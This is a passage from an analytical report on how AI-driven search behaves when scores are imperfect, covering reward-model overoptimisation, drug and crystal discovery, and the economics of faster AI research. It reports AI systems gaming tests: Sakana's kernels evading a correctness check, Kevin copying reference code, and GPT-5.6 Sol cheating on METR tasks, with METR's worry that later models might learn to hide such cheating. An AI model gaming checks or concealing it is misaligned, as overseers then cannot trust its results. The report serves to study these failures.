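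Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the search could go further before the gold score fell. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from the search, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from the original model. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping the training early and didn't produce a better gold score at any given distance.

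Ordinary noise can't explain why the curves turn down, because in the example with normal errors a higher score always means a higher expected value. Gao and colleagues think the decline comes mainly from answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For instance, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length even after extra words stop helping.

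These experiments used GPT-3 models, and the gold standard was also a model, so they can't measure how far the gold model's scores differ from what people want. The researchers also warned that a more capable system might manipulate its score on purpose, which could break the pattern. But the pattern extends beyond their setup. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that train on people's preferences without a separate reward model.

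Gao and colleagues couldn't find a simple law for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the permitted KL divergence, the achievable gain is roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K).

They derived this from a simplified mathematical model, then tested how the gain depends on M with a 70-billion-weight gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the formula explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in the best gain. A formula with log M in place of its square root explained 99.0 per cent, too close to tell which is right, though the tests on larger proxies favoured the square root. The formula also fitted well when a third of the labels were wrong.

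If the law holds, the amount of data quickly limits what a search can achieve. Doubling the gain requires quadrupling log M, so a project with 1,000 comparisons would need a trillion. In best-of-n sampling, K is close to log n, so trying ten times as many answers is worthwhile only with about ten times as many comparisons. Searching much more on the same data brings no extra gain and may do harm.

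*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) takes the argument to its extreme by proving that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable AI system pursuing a fixed objective defined by outcomes will cause a catastrophe. Under the same conditions, random behaviour is safe, and limiting the system's capability by the right amount produces valuable results. The theorem covers systems that act in complex environments, so it applies to a wing optimiser only if people give it a far wider model and a way to act.

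### Kernels that fooled their tests

A kernel's running time is an exact score only if the kernel also computes the right answer. If the correctness test can pass a kernel that gives wrong answers, running time becomes a proxy score with some very large errors.

In February 2025 Sakana AI, a Japanese start-up, announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used an LLM-driven evolutionary search to write kernels for Nvidia chips. The company claimed that common operations ran 10 to 100 times faster than in PyTorch. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (Halfacree, 2025) reports that outsiders failed to verify the speed-ups. Sakana then admitted that the system had found a flaw in the evaluation code that let some kernels avoid the correctness check, and apologised. The company had caught the system cheating in another way before the announcement and thrown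 out those results, but it had missed this exploit.

*Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, September 2025) presents Sakana's revised work. On 200 tasks from KernelBench, a standard set of kernel problems, Sakana's search appeared to make the code 3.13 times faster on average. Without the tasks that had exploitable flaws, the average fell to 1.49. Some of the fake speed-ups were between 50 and 120 times. Only six fake speed-ups of 60 times among 200 tasks would raise an average of 1.49 to about 3.2.

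The corrected result is still a useful gain, and the search did produce working kernels. But the errors were tens of times larger than the real improvements, much like the bug in the table. A search that ranks kernels by speed will put the ones with such errors first, and a stronger search will find more of them.

Other groups had the same problem. *Kevin* (2025), which describes a model trained by reinforcement learning to write kernels, reports that reward hacking was common. For example, the model sometimes copied the reference program instead of writing a kernel, so its developers added strict rules against this. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* changed the tasks and tests, and added guidance on judging whether a claimed speed-up is plausible.

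The original results also made extra work for later researchers. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) compares its own kernels with Sakana's archive of about 30,000. For each of 59 problems, the researchers reviewed the fastest kernel recorded as correct. If it gamed the test or merely called PyTorch, they rejected it and reviewed the next fastest.

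### A time horizon that depends on how people count cheating

Errors of this kind also affect estimates of how capable an AI system is. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. The model cheated on some of them by exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task ruled out. METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

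| How METR treats cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (the usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Under the usual rule, the model is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. The highest figure is far outside the range METR's tasks can reliably measure, and METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. Counting cheating as failure is too harsh if the model could have solved the task honestly, while counting it as success credits the model with work it hasn't shown it can do. The middle option leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most.

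METR therefore relied instead on scores that OpenAI shared and on the general trend in AI capabilities, and concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals and could not fully automate AI R&D. That seems reasonable, but it is a much less direct way to answer a question the time horizon was supposed to help settle. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication, although METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

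### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to test the winner again. A new test with independent errors gives an unbiased estimate of its value. More accurate scores also improve the search itself, and once the search is large, they help more than extra candidates do. In the example with normal errors, testing a million candidates twice and averaging the scores finds one worth about 4.0, while testing two million candidates once takes the same number of tests and finds one worth about 3.5.

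A second test helps only if it doesn't share the first one's flaws. On mathematics and code, Wen and colleagues found that methods that exploited patterns in the data still did well on a separate set of questions meant to be different. Held-out tests also become less reliable with reuse, as happened when Anthropic's automated researchers could submit unlimited answers. Wen and colleagues recommend testing on entirely new datasets, which someone has to build and keep out of the agents' reach.

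Another remedy is to average several reward models, or to trust the most pessimistic. Averaging removes only the errors that the models don't share. If each model's error has a variance of 1 and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the average of k models has an error variance of

ρ + (1 − ρ)/k.

With ρ = 0.5, ten models reduce the variance to 0.55, and no number of models can reduce it below 0.5. Models trained on the same data often make the same mistakes. Aouad and colleagues cite earlier work which found that such ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it.

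People can also keep the search close to designs they already understand, where the score is more reliable. This rules out the worst errors but also some of the best discoveries. For example, searches over recurrent cells could not have found the transformer. The limit is also hard to set, because the proxy score keeps rising after the true value has peaked, so finding the peak requires some measurements of the true value. Even a search that stays very close to known designs can fail if the score has heavy-tailed errors.

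A formal proof removes the error altogether, but only for properties that people can state precisely. Lange and colleagues tried a less demanding check for kernels, in which language models read the code and predict whether it will fail. Their predictions were right 73 to 82 per cent of the time. The check saves time because compiling a kernel takes at least a minute, but people still have to run the kernels that pass.

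Finally, people can run the real experiment on only the top-scoring candidates. For a training recipe, this means a larger run. If they rank 1,000 candidates by the noisy score and measure the true value of the top ten, the best of those is worth about 3.0 on average, compared with 2.3 for the top scorer alone and 3.24 for the best of all 1,000. Ten real experiments therefore recover most of the value lost to noise. In the example with the bug, however, the top ten of a million candidates would all rank there because of the bug, so they would be no better than ten picked at random. The best of them would be worth about 1.5 on average, compared with 3.4 for the winner of the same search without the bug. The researchers would at least learn that their score was broken, and could fix it and search again.

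### Slower research and hidden failures

Imperfect scores slow down useful AI research. Once a search is strong, further gains come mostly from better tests, more data and larger experiments, which a better optimiser does not directly supply. This supports the sceptics on speed, but not completely. More search still helps if the score's errors are light-tailed, and when an optimiser reveals a flaw in the score, people may then be able to fix it.

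This slowdown doesn't affect all research equally, so it would be a mistake to count it as a safety benefit. Someone who wants a program that breaks into a particular computer can check whether it gets in, but there are only proxy scores to search on for a model that will behave well in every situation. Strong optimisers could therefore speed up the development of some dangerous capabilities more than the work of making AI systems safe.

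A false result can also do harm before anyone notices it. Chen and colleagues describe automated researchers that write fluent papers whose claims are hard to audit. If other people or agents build on such a claim, its errors enter their work. A fake speed-up in a kernel mostly wastes time, but a training method that only appears to remove dangerous behaviour could lead a company to release a model it should have withheld.

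GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating was easy to see, which METR found somewhat reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would notice worse behaviour too. METR would worry more about a later model that showed far fewer problems, because training might have taught it to avoid detection. Outside testers who see a model only shortly before its release can't tell whether it has stopped cheating or become better at hiding it. METR says they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to find out.

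## Results in chemistry, biology and materials

The 2013 thought experiment described a search for a cancer drug inside a model of a cell. Drug companies now run similar searches in much narrower models, so there is some record of how long each stage takes. One of the most advanced examples is rentosertib, a candidate drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years.

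### From a protein to a patient

*A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) describes two searches run by Insilico Medicine, the company behind rentosertib. The first ranked proteins as possible drug targets, using measurements of patients' tissue, maps of how genes interact, and the text of papers and grant applications. To test the ranking method, the developers trained it on data from before a certain date and checked whether it picked the targets that drug companies turned to afterwards. This is a proxy score, because it measures which targets interested the industry, and many of those fail. For fibrosis, the method ranked TNIK first, which nobody had studied as a target for this disease.

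The second search looked for a molecule that would block TNIK. Thirty programs proposed structures in parallel and shared their scores. The domain model covered one pocket on one protein, far less than a cell. Chemists made the most promising compounds and found several that bound TNIK strongly. But the leading ones broke down quickly in liver tests, interfered with enzymes that process other drugs, and dissolved poorly. The team had already selected them for drug-like properties, so the predictions had missed these faults. The team needed more chemistry and laboratory tests to arrive at rentosertib.

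The work took about 18 months from finding the target to choosing a candidate. Insilico Medicine's *AI Meets IPF* gives an industry average of two and a half to four years for reaching that point.

The results of the phase 2a trial, an early test in patients, came out in 2025. Seventy-one people in China took either the drug, on one of three dosing schedules, or a placebo for 12 weeks. Doctors measured how much air each person could breathe out after a full breath. The 18 patients who took 60 milligrams once a day gained an average of 98.4 millilitres (95 per cent confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9). The 17 on the placebo lost an average of 20.3 millilitres (interval for the change −116.1 to 75.6).

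The difference is 118.7 millilitres. Treating the two groups as independent gives a rough 95 per cent interval of −11 to 248, so the trial doesn't quite rule out chance. The 60-milligram group was also the best of three, so a larger trial will probably show a smaller difference, for the same reason that the optimiser's curse occurs. The trial was mainly meant to check safety, and *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* (2026) describes the drug as safe and tolerable, with rare side effects that included liver toxicity and diarrhoea.

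In *Machine learning drives progress in fibrosis treatment*, Saintsing reports further doubts from Simon Cruwys, a pharmacologist who did not work on the trial. Cruwys said that Insilico had used the industry's standard biological pathways, datasets and animal tests, an approach that had produced no new treatment for the disease in 14 years. He also asked why rentosertib brought no extra benefit to patients already taking one of the two existing drugs. Insilico Medicine describes a similar trend in patients with and without those drugs, but admits that the groups were too small for a firm conclusion.

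A phase 3 trial that is now under way is a much better test. In September 2026, Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the first dose in the trial, which should enrol 320 patients at 47 centres and treat them for 52 weeks. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years from that point if everything goes well.

| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| Finding the target and designing the candidate | About 18 months |
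| From the candidate to the first test in people | About 12 months |
| Phase 2a, from first enrolment to last patient | About 14 months |
| From the start of phase 3 to approval | Three to four years, if all goes well |

The project began around 2019, so the whole path will take at least ten years, including the gaps between trials. The company saved between 12 and 30 months compared with the industry average. If the remaining design work had taken no time, it would have saved another 18 months. Most of the remaining time is spent giving people the drug and waiting to see its effects, which no search method can shorten.

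A better argument for optimisers in medicine is that they might find drugs that fail less often. If, for example, one in ten candidates entering trials reaches patients, a method that raised this to two in ten would halve the number of trial programmes behind each approved drug, which would be worth far more than a faster design stage. But one candidate isn't enough to estimate a success rate, and Insilico Medicine acknowledged when it published the phase 2a results that no drug discovered using AI had yet made it through clinical testing.

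### Millions of predicted crystals

New materials don't need clinical trials, so optimisers might save a larger share of development time for materials than for drugs. In 2023 Google DeepMind published results from GNoME, a system of neural networks that predicts which crystals are stable. It proposed 2.2 million structures.

Researchers usually score a crystal by comparing its energy with that of whatever else its atoms could form. Suppose two elements, A and B, have energy 0, and a known compound with equal parts of each has an energy of −100 per atom. A proposed compound has three parts A to one part B. The same atoms could instead form a mixture that is half pure A and half the known compound, with an average energy of −50. If the new compound has an energy of −60, the calculation predicts that it is stable. At −40, it should tend to break up into the mixture. Researchers say a compound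 is "on the hull" if no mixture of the same atoms has a lower energy.

Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery*, examined GNoME's output and reported "scant evidence for compounds that fulfill the trifecta of novelty, credibility, and utility". One complaint, quoted by The Stack, is that many entries put different metals in separate, regular positions when real crystals would probably mix them. They also thought DeepMind should call its results crystalline inorganic compounds rather than materials. According to Silicon Republic, DeepMind stood by all the claims in its paper.

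Mixing matters because these energy calculations normally apply at absolute zero, and heat favours disorder. If two elements mix at random, in equal amounts, across half the positions in a crystal, the disorder lowers the free energy per atom by

½ × kT × ln 2,

where T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At 1,000 °C that comes to about 38 millielectronvolts (meV). Many predicted compounds are on the hull by a margin of less than 20. Mixing usually costs some energy too, so these numbers don't prove that a given crystal will be disordered, but they suggest why a calculation that leaves out heat could so often favour the wrong structure.

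### The robot laboratory and its correction

The A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley, California, was an attempt to make new compounds as quickly as computers predict them. Language models trained on published papers suggested recipes, robots mixed and heated the powders, and software identified the products from how they scattered X-rays. If a recipe failed, the system searched for a better one.

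The original 2023 paper claimed 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days. Leeman and colleagues reanalysed the X-ray data and concluded that none of them was new, as Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) recount in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*. They judged that about two thirds were more likely to be known compounds in which elements had mixed, and that chemists had already reported most of the rest. In *Author Correction*, published in January 2026, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues from the A-Lab team acknowledged that their claims of novelty were open to misinterpretation and said they had meant that the targets were new to their prediction system. The corrected version of *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* gives 36 compounds from 57 targets, which still include partly disordered versions.

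The robots worked quickly, averaging about seven hours per target. The weak point was the evaluator, in this case the software and people who decided what the robots had made. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem with such laboratories. A single score falls both when the system chooses a bad experiment and when the equipment carries out a good one badly, so researchers can't tell from the score which to fix. A laboratory can also process more samples without producing better evidence.

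*Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery* (2026), a review of automated laboratories, still repeats the first count of 41 new compounds.

### What forms when people make the compounds

Di Gianluca and colleagues ran a stricter test. They tried to make 34 compounds that public databases list as stable or nearly so, melting the ingredients together with an electric arc and comparing the samples' X-ray patterns with the predicted ones. They kept some samples at 1,000 °C for a week to let the atoms settle.

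| What happened | Number of compounds |
|---|---|
| The predicted structure formed | 6 |
| A different ordered structure formed | 2 |
| Elements mixed where the prediction separated them | 10 |
| Another kind of mixed solid formed | 1 |
| The ingredients formed several other compounds | 11 |
| The predicted structure was absent and the result unclear | 4 |

Only three of the six compounds in the first row were clearly new. The team later did a more thorough search and found two of the others already in the literature, and the last was closely related to a known compound. That makes three full successes in 34 attempts, or about one in 11.

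These compounds came from general databases rather than GNoME specifically, so the result doesn't directly test DeepMind's list. The success rate also varies widely with the chemistry. Di Gianluca and colleagues describe an earlier project on one well-understood family of compounds, in which 15 of 16 predicted compounds were new and formed as expected. In another project, on sulfides and selenides, none of the 15 predictions succeeded. The first project may have done well because chemists already had good intuitions about that family, the kind of knowledge sceptics say people have to put into a domain model.

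The list of 34 could have been shortened with little computation by using an existing model that estimates the probability of disorder, in which elements mix, from the chemical formula alone. The model gave a probability above 50 per cent to nine of the ten compounds in the third row, and 20 per cent or less to the three new ones. Dropping every compound above 50 per cent would have cut the list to about 20 without losing a success. It would have removed few of the compounds that broke up into others, because most of them had a low predicted probability of disorder.

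Improving the filter is more useful than adding candidates, because there are already far more candidates than laboratories can test. Several databases each list around 100,000 compounds as stable. At the A-Lab's pace of 57 targets in 17 days, one such laboratory would need more than 80 years of continuous work to try to make 100,000. This would show only which ones form, and researchers would still have to test whether any of them makes a better battery or superconductor. Smit and Garcia (2026), in *The data-only illusion in materials discovery*, also argue that scarce data and difficult synthesis limit AI in this field, and that AI needs to be combined with chemical insight.

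### Harmful designs

Drug designers normally penalise toxicity. In a 2022 commentary, Urbina and colleagues reported that when they rewarded it instead, a drug-design model proposed many toxic molecules within hours.

This case shows that an optimiser without goals can still be dangerous. The system was a tool in Karnofsky's sense, and nothing in it was trying to hurt people or escape from a computer. It returned harmful designs because its users had changed the objective, which is the kind of misuse that worried Wei Dai.

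But nobody made any of the molecules, and their toxicity was also only a prediction. The rentosertib and crystal projects both suggest that it is hard to get from a high score on a computer to a substance that behaves as predicted.

A randomised trial by Hong and colleagues (February 2026) tested whether language models help with laboratory work, using 153 participants who had no laboratory experience. Of those with help from a language model, 5.2 per cent completed the core laboratory sequence, compared with 6.6 per cent of those who had only the internet.

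If the two groups were about equal in size, those percentages correspond to four and five people. A rough 95 per cent interval for the effect of the language model runs from 9 percentage points worse to 6 points better, so the trial found no benefit but could easily have missed one that doubled the success rate. It used models from mid-2025 and tested general assistance, not a search for designs. Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with the more capable models of 2026. A trial of beginners is also weak evidence about trained chemists or biologists, who could make better use of a design and need less help in the laboratory.

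Physical laboratory work is an obstacle for now, but it may not be permanent, because automated laboratories are designed to remove it. The same equipment that helps a drug company would also help someone trying to cause harm.

### Testing a design where it was found

The main difference between these fields and AI research is how long it takes to find out whether a design works.

| Test | Time for one test |
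|---|---|
| One of Karpathy's small training runs | 5 minutes |
| One target in the A-Lab | About 7 hours on average |
| Heating one crystal sample so its atoms settle | 1 week |
| Rentosertib's phase 2a trial | About 14 months |

An agent like Karpathy's can test each candidate on the computer that generated it. Programs also don't need to be manufactured. A faster kernel can run on thousands of machines the same day, while a new crystal made once in a small furnace may take years to produce in useful amounts.

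The economic model in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) divides research into tasks, some done by machines and some by people. In it, a small improvement in the machines speeds up progress in proportion to their share of the budget. If machine tasks take 20 per cent of a project's spending, making the machines 10 per cent better at them speeds up the project by about 2 per cent. If they take 80 per cent, the same improvement speeds it up by about 8 per cent. Jones lists the steps towards a cancer drug, from finding the mutation to tests in cells, animals and people. AlphaFold helped greatly with one early step, working out a protein's shape, but left the later ones much as they were.

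The two kinds of field overlap somewhat. Some physical tests are quick. The same review that repeats the A-Lab's old count describes an automated system that can make and measure about 216 thin-film devices, such as experimental solar cells, in a working day. Some parts of AI research, such as manufacturing new chips and building data centres, are slow and physical, and a frontier training run can take months.

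Still, most of the AI research loop runs on computers, so the record in drugs and crystals is a poor guide to how fast AI itself could improve. The same difference affects how quickly dangerous capabilities could be used. Somebody has to build a weapon from its design, which leaves time for things to go wrong and for other people to notice, but a program that breaks into computers or does AI research unsupervised can be used as soon as it is written.

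## Whether separate gains add up to faster AI progress

A company that tests designs on its own computers can make many small gains in a year, such as a faster kernel, a cleaner dataset or a shorter training run. Whether these gains speed up its research as a whole depends on how much of the work they affect and whether each one makes the next easier to find.

### How far free search would go

The computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that speeding up one part of a job has a limited effect on the whole. If a fraction p of the work becomes s times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole job becomes

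1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast. Suppose, for illustration, that researchers spend 40 per cent of their time on searches that a program can score. If an optimiser makes those searches ten times as fast, research goes 1.56 times as fast. If the searches take no time at all, it goes 1.67 times as fast. Search would have to fill half of researchers' time before free search could double the pace, and 90 per cent before it could raise it tenfold.

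Amdahl's law assumes that research needs every kind of work in fixed proportions. In practice, researchers could use plentiful search to save on other things, for instance by testing every setting instead of thinking hard about which ones to try. The economic model by Jones allows for this with a number for how strongly the tasks hold one another back. Call it b, where a larger b means a tighter bottleneck. If machines do a share γ of the tasks, and go from exactly as cost-effective as people to completely free, the model's equations imply that research speeds up by a factor of

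(1 / (1 − γ))^(1 + 1/b).

When b is infinite, this is Amdahl's limit, so the speed-up from machines that do 40 per cent of the tasks is again 1.67 times. When b is 1, the speed-up is 2.78 times.

Most of that benefit comes early. With b = 1, machines that are 100 times as cost-effective as people speed up research 2.44 times. By then they take only about 6 per cent of the budget, so making them another 10 per cent more cost-effective speeds up research by only about 0.6 per cent, compared with about 4 per cent at the start. Having machines take over further tasks helps much more. If they did 80 per cent of tasks, the limit on the speed-up would be 5 times in the strict case and 25 times with b = 1.

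*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes this distinction in a model of AI progress. In the model, better technology produces more research per unit of computing and also reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. If an advance cut that share from 60 to 40 per cent, Amdahl's limit would rise from 1.67 to 2.5. A reliable way to score research directions would raise this limit, but a faster optimiser for kernels would not.

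### The value of a 1 per cent saving

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, give AlphaEvolve's 1 per cent cut in Gemini's training time as an example of AI speeding up AI research. To see how much it matters, we can compare it with the usual rate of improvement. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses an estimate that algorithms improve threefold a year, which means that developers can reach the same level of capability with a third of the computing one year later. A saving of 1 per cent is then worth

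365 × ln(1/0.99) / ln 3 ≈ 3.3 days

of ordinary progress. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, as a more recent estimate in the same paper suggests, it is worth 1.6 days. Developers would need about 109 separate savings of this size, or two a week, to account for a threefold improvement in a year. The calculation leaves out the engineers' time that AlphaEvolve also saved, which could easily be worth more than three days.

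Large gains on one part of the work can also run out. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* predicts "growth spurts" if AI helps with only some of the algorithms that go into a model. If two processes each take half of the computing, making one of them ten times as efficient makes the whole 1.82 times as efficient. Further improvements to that process can never make the whole more than twice as efficient. Some algorithms also have a limit of their own. A kernel that already runs at 50 per cent efficiency can at most double in speed. If it took up all of the training time, that doubling would be worth seven and a half months of progress at the threefold rate, but developers could make that gain only once.

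According to the paper, AI will probably help more with making finished models run faster than with designing new architectures. A strong optimiser could therefore produce a burst of savings in computing time, after which research would continue at roughly the same pace as before.

### When each gain speeds up the next

The usual reply is that AI research differs from other work because the AI systems it produces can do the research. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, imagine AI systems that can do every task in AI research while hardware stays fixed. In their simplest example, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the efficiency of the software. After two months, the same hardware can run two AI researchers.

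Ideas also get harder to find, so the next doubling takes more papers. If it takes three papers instead of two, the two researchers finish in a month and a half. If every later doubling also needs 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, the doublings keep getting quicker, and in theory infinitely many fit into eight months. If each doubling instead needs three times as many papers as the one before, the first three take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, so progress slows down.

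Eth and Davidson summarise this contest with a number r, the returns to software research. It is the number of times software doubles each time the total research effort so far doubles. Software counts as doubled if the same hardware can do twice as much research, whether by running more AI researchers or better ones. Each doubling then takes

2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. If the first takes a month, the next few go as follows.

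| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | First five doublings, in days |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long | 30, 41, 55, 74, 100 |
| 1 | The same | 30, 30, 30, 30, 30 |
| 3 | 0.63 times as long | 30, 19, 12, 7.6, 4.8 |

If r is above 1, progress accelerates until r falls, which must happen as software approaches the limits of what the hardware can do. If r is below 1, the boost fades but can still be large. In the first row, software becomes 32 times as good in 300 days. Eth and Davidson think this is roughly comparable to the current yearly improvement in leading AI systems from software and hardware together.

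Eth and Davidson estimate r mostly from work by the research group Epoch AI, which compared improvement in several kinds of software with growth in research effort. The central estimates were 1.4 for image recognition (with a range from 0.8 to 2.4), 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for data efficiency in reinforcement learning, and 3.5 for satisfiability solvers. Because these figures leave out some kinds of progress, such as new capabilities, they adjust upwards and put r for AI software at about 1 to 4, with high uncertainty.

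The figure for satisfiability solvers is especially relevant here, because these solvers are close to being general-purpose optimisers. People have evidently been able to improve them quickly. But a better solver doesn't write the next solver, or at most does a small part of the work. If doubling the quality of an optimiser multiplies research effort by 2^e, the condition for acceleration becomes

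r × e > 1.

For small improvements in Jones's model, e is the share of research spending that goes to the machine's tasks. With an r of 3.5, progress would accelerate only if that share were above 29 per cent. At 20 per cent, r times e is 0.7 and the boost fades. The share also falls as the machine gets better at a fixed set of tasks, so an optimiser's improvements could start the acceleration and later stop it. For gains to keep compounding, the optimiser would have to keep taking on work that people now do.

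Eth and Davidson avoid this problem by assuming full automation from the start, so their estimate has little bearing on an optimiser that only searches. They also note that partial automation lets people concentrate on the remaining tasks. If AI does 95 per cent of the tasks, all the human researchers can move to the last 5 per cent, which then gets 20 times as much effort, and 20 times is also the largest speed-up that Amdahl's law allows in this case.

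### Experiments that need more computing

All the estimates of r come from years when computing power was growing fast. Some of the progress credited to researchers in these estimates may have come from running more and larger experiments. If so, much more thinking on the same hardware would produce less progress than the estimates of r imply.

How much AI research speeds up depends on how easily thinking can replace computing, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Suppose research uses thinking and computing with equal weight, and AI supplies 1,000 times as much thinking while computing stays fixed. With σ = 0.5, effective research effort roughly doubles, and more thinking could not take it beyond double. With σ = 1 it grows 32-fold, and with σ = 2 it grows 266-fold. Whitfill and Wu show that a self-sustaining explosion in AI progress is plausible if σ is above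 1. If σ is below 1, an explosion would require each advance to make the next so much easier that a fixed number of human researchers could also set one off, which they consider fairly implausible.

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from the choices of four AI companies, OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, between 2014 and 2024, when computing became much cheaper relative to salaries. If computing and employees are easy to substitute, companies should have bought a lot more computing per employee as its relative price fell. On this basis, they estimated σ at 2.58.

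They then counted experiments instead of computing. A company's models get larger every year, so an experiment close to the size of its best model also needs more computing every year. By this measure, research became more expensive relative to salaries, and the estimate of σ was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra thinking without extra experiments would produce no extra progress.

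The paper doesn't settle which version is right, and its data are too weak for either side to rely on much. It has only 27 yearly observations, and it assumes that every company's research computing was always one third of its training computing, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that their second estimate could be badly wrong if that ratio has changed over time. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a very different estimate for OpenAI that year, in which 90 per cent of R&D computing went to experiments and only 10 per cent to final training runs.

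Eth and Davidson suggest several ways around the shortage. With more efficient algorithms, experiments of a given size need less computing. AI researchers could also choose experiments more carefully, catch bugs before a run starts and stop it once the answer is clear. Small experiments might often be enough, since OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing. Researchers could also focus on methods that need little training, such as better prompts and better software around a model.

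The first reply works only if useful experiments stay the same size. If the best model grows as algorithms improve, researchers may need larger experiments to learn anything about it, which would cancel the saving. Eth and Davidson concede this point. The transformer is a good example because its advantage grew with scale.

A better optimiser could ease the shortage of computing or add to it. If it finds an equally good candidate in a tenth of the trials, it has the same effect on that search as ten times as much computing, but if it only proposes candidates faster, testing them takes more computing. Revenue from better AI could also ease the shortage by paying for more chips, though building and powering them takes longer than changing software.

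### Searches that rewrite their own methods

*EvoX* (Liu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an optimiser can learn to search with fewer trials. It describes an LLM-driven evolutionary search that changes its own strategy. The strategy determines which earlier programs go into the language model's prompt, and whether the prompt calls for a small refinement or a complete redesign. People normally fix these rules in advance. EvoX begins by choosing programs at random and checks its progress after every tenth of its budget. If the best score has barely risen, a language model reads a record of past strategies and their results, then writes a new strategy.

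In one task, EvoX had to write a filter that removes noise from a changing signal without lagging behind it. Random choice soon stalled, and so did repeatedly refining the best program. EvoX then combined programs with different strengths, which raised the score by 0.119. Bolder redesigns later added 0.056, and a final round of small refinements added 0.022. The result was 34 per cent better than a fixed random strategy achieved with the same 100 attempts.

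EvoX also did well across 196 tasks. On 172 programming problems, its median score was 75.5 out of 100, compared with 56.2 for the best rival system. On a geometry problem, it used less than a dollar's worth of language-model calls to beat a score that OpenEvolve had spent $15.40 to reach. However, each of the three gains on the signal task was less than half the size of the one before, and EvoX starts again from random choice on every new task. The language model that writes the strategies also never changes, so the system doesn't get better at improving strategies from one task to the next.

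In *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization*, Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra (2026) had language models redesign a solver for 3-SAT, the standard form of satisfiability. The solver simulates a physical system that comes to rest when it reaches a solution. The search produced 414 designs, and Zhang and colleagues compared the leading one with a carefully tuned version of the original on new 3-SAT problems, each built around a known solution.

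| Variables in the puzzle | Median steps, tuned original | Median steps, new design | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,280 | 655,000 | 35,000 | 19 times |
| 1,810 | 3,097,000 | 125,000 | 25 times |
| 2,560 | More than 25,000,000 | 655,000 | More than 38 times |

For a puzzle with N variables, the number of steps grew roughly as N^2.51 with the original solver and N^1.46 with the new one. Doubling the puzzle from 1,280 to 2,560 variables multiplied the new solver's steps by nearly 19, compared with about 2.8 under the second formula. Zhang and colleagues note that the curves bend upwards at the largest sizes. People who doubt that any fast general solver exists would expect this too. The new solver is much faster on the puzzles they tested, but its lower exponent is a poor guide to how it would perform on larger ones.

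During the search, the language models rewrote the objective as well as the solver. They wrote 42 objectives, and the system gave more weight to those that tended to agree with the others. This is an attempt to automate the part of research that sceptics say limits its speed. It is unclear how much this helped. In a follow-up test, the full system found solvers that could handle puzzles of up to 1,280 variables. With one fixed objective chosen by experts, one run reached 2,560 variables and another got no further than 640. The evolving objectives may make results more consistent, but there were too few runs to tell.

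This search shows that one kind of optimiser can produce a much better optimiser of another kind. However, the improved 3-SAT solver wasn't used to design its successors, so the search isn't evidence of a feedback loop.

### An agent that rewrites research agents

The closest test of such a loop comes from the company Weco AI. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one agent rewrites the code of another. The second agent then works on a set of AI research tasks with a fixed budget and is graded by its results on hidden data. If its grade beats the previous best, the next rewrite starts from that agent. The language models stay the same throughout, so any improvement comes from the code around them.

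The main run lasted eight days and tried 99 rewrites. Seven of them raised the best grade, from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's commercial agent, which its engineers had developed over two years, scored 0.749. Among other changes, the new agent pursued several approaches at once and gave the language model short summaries instead of the full history of earlier attempts, which left more of the budget for further attempts.

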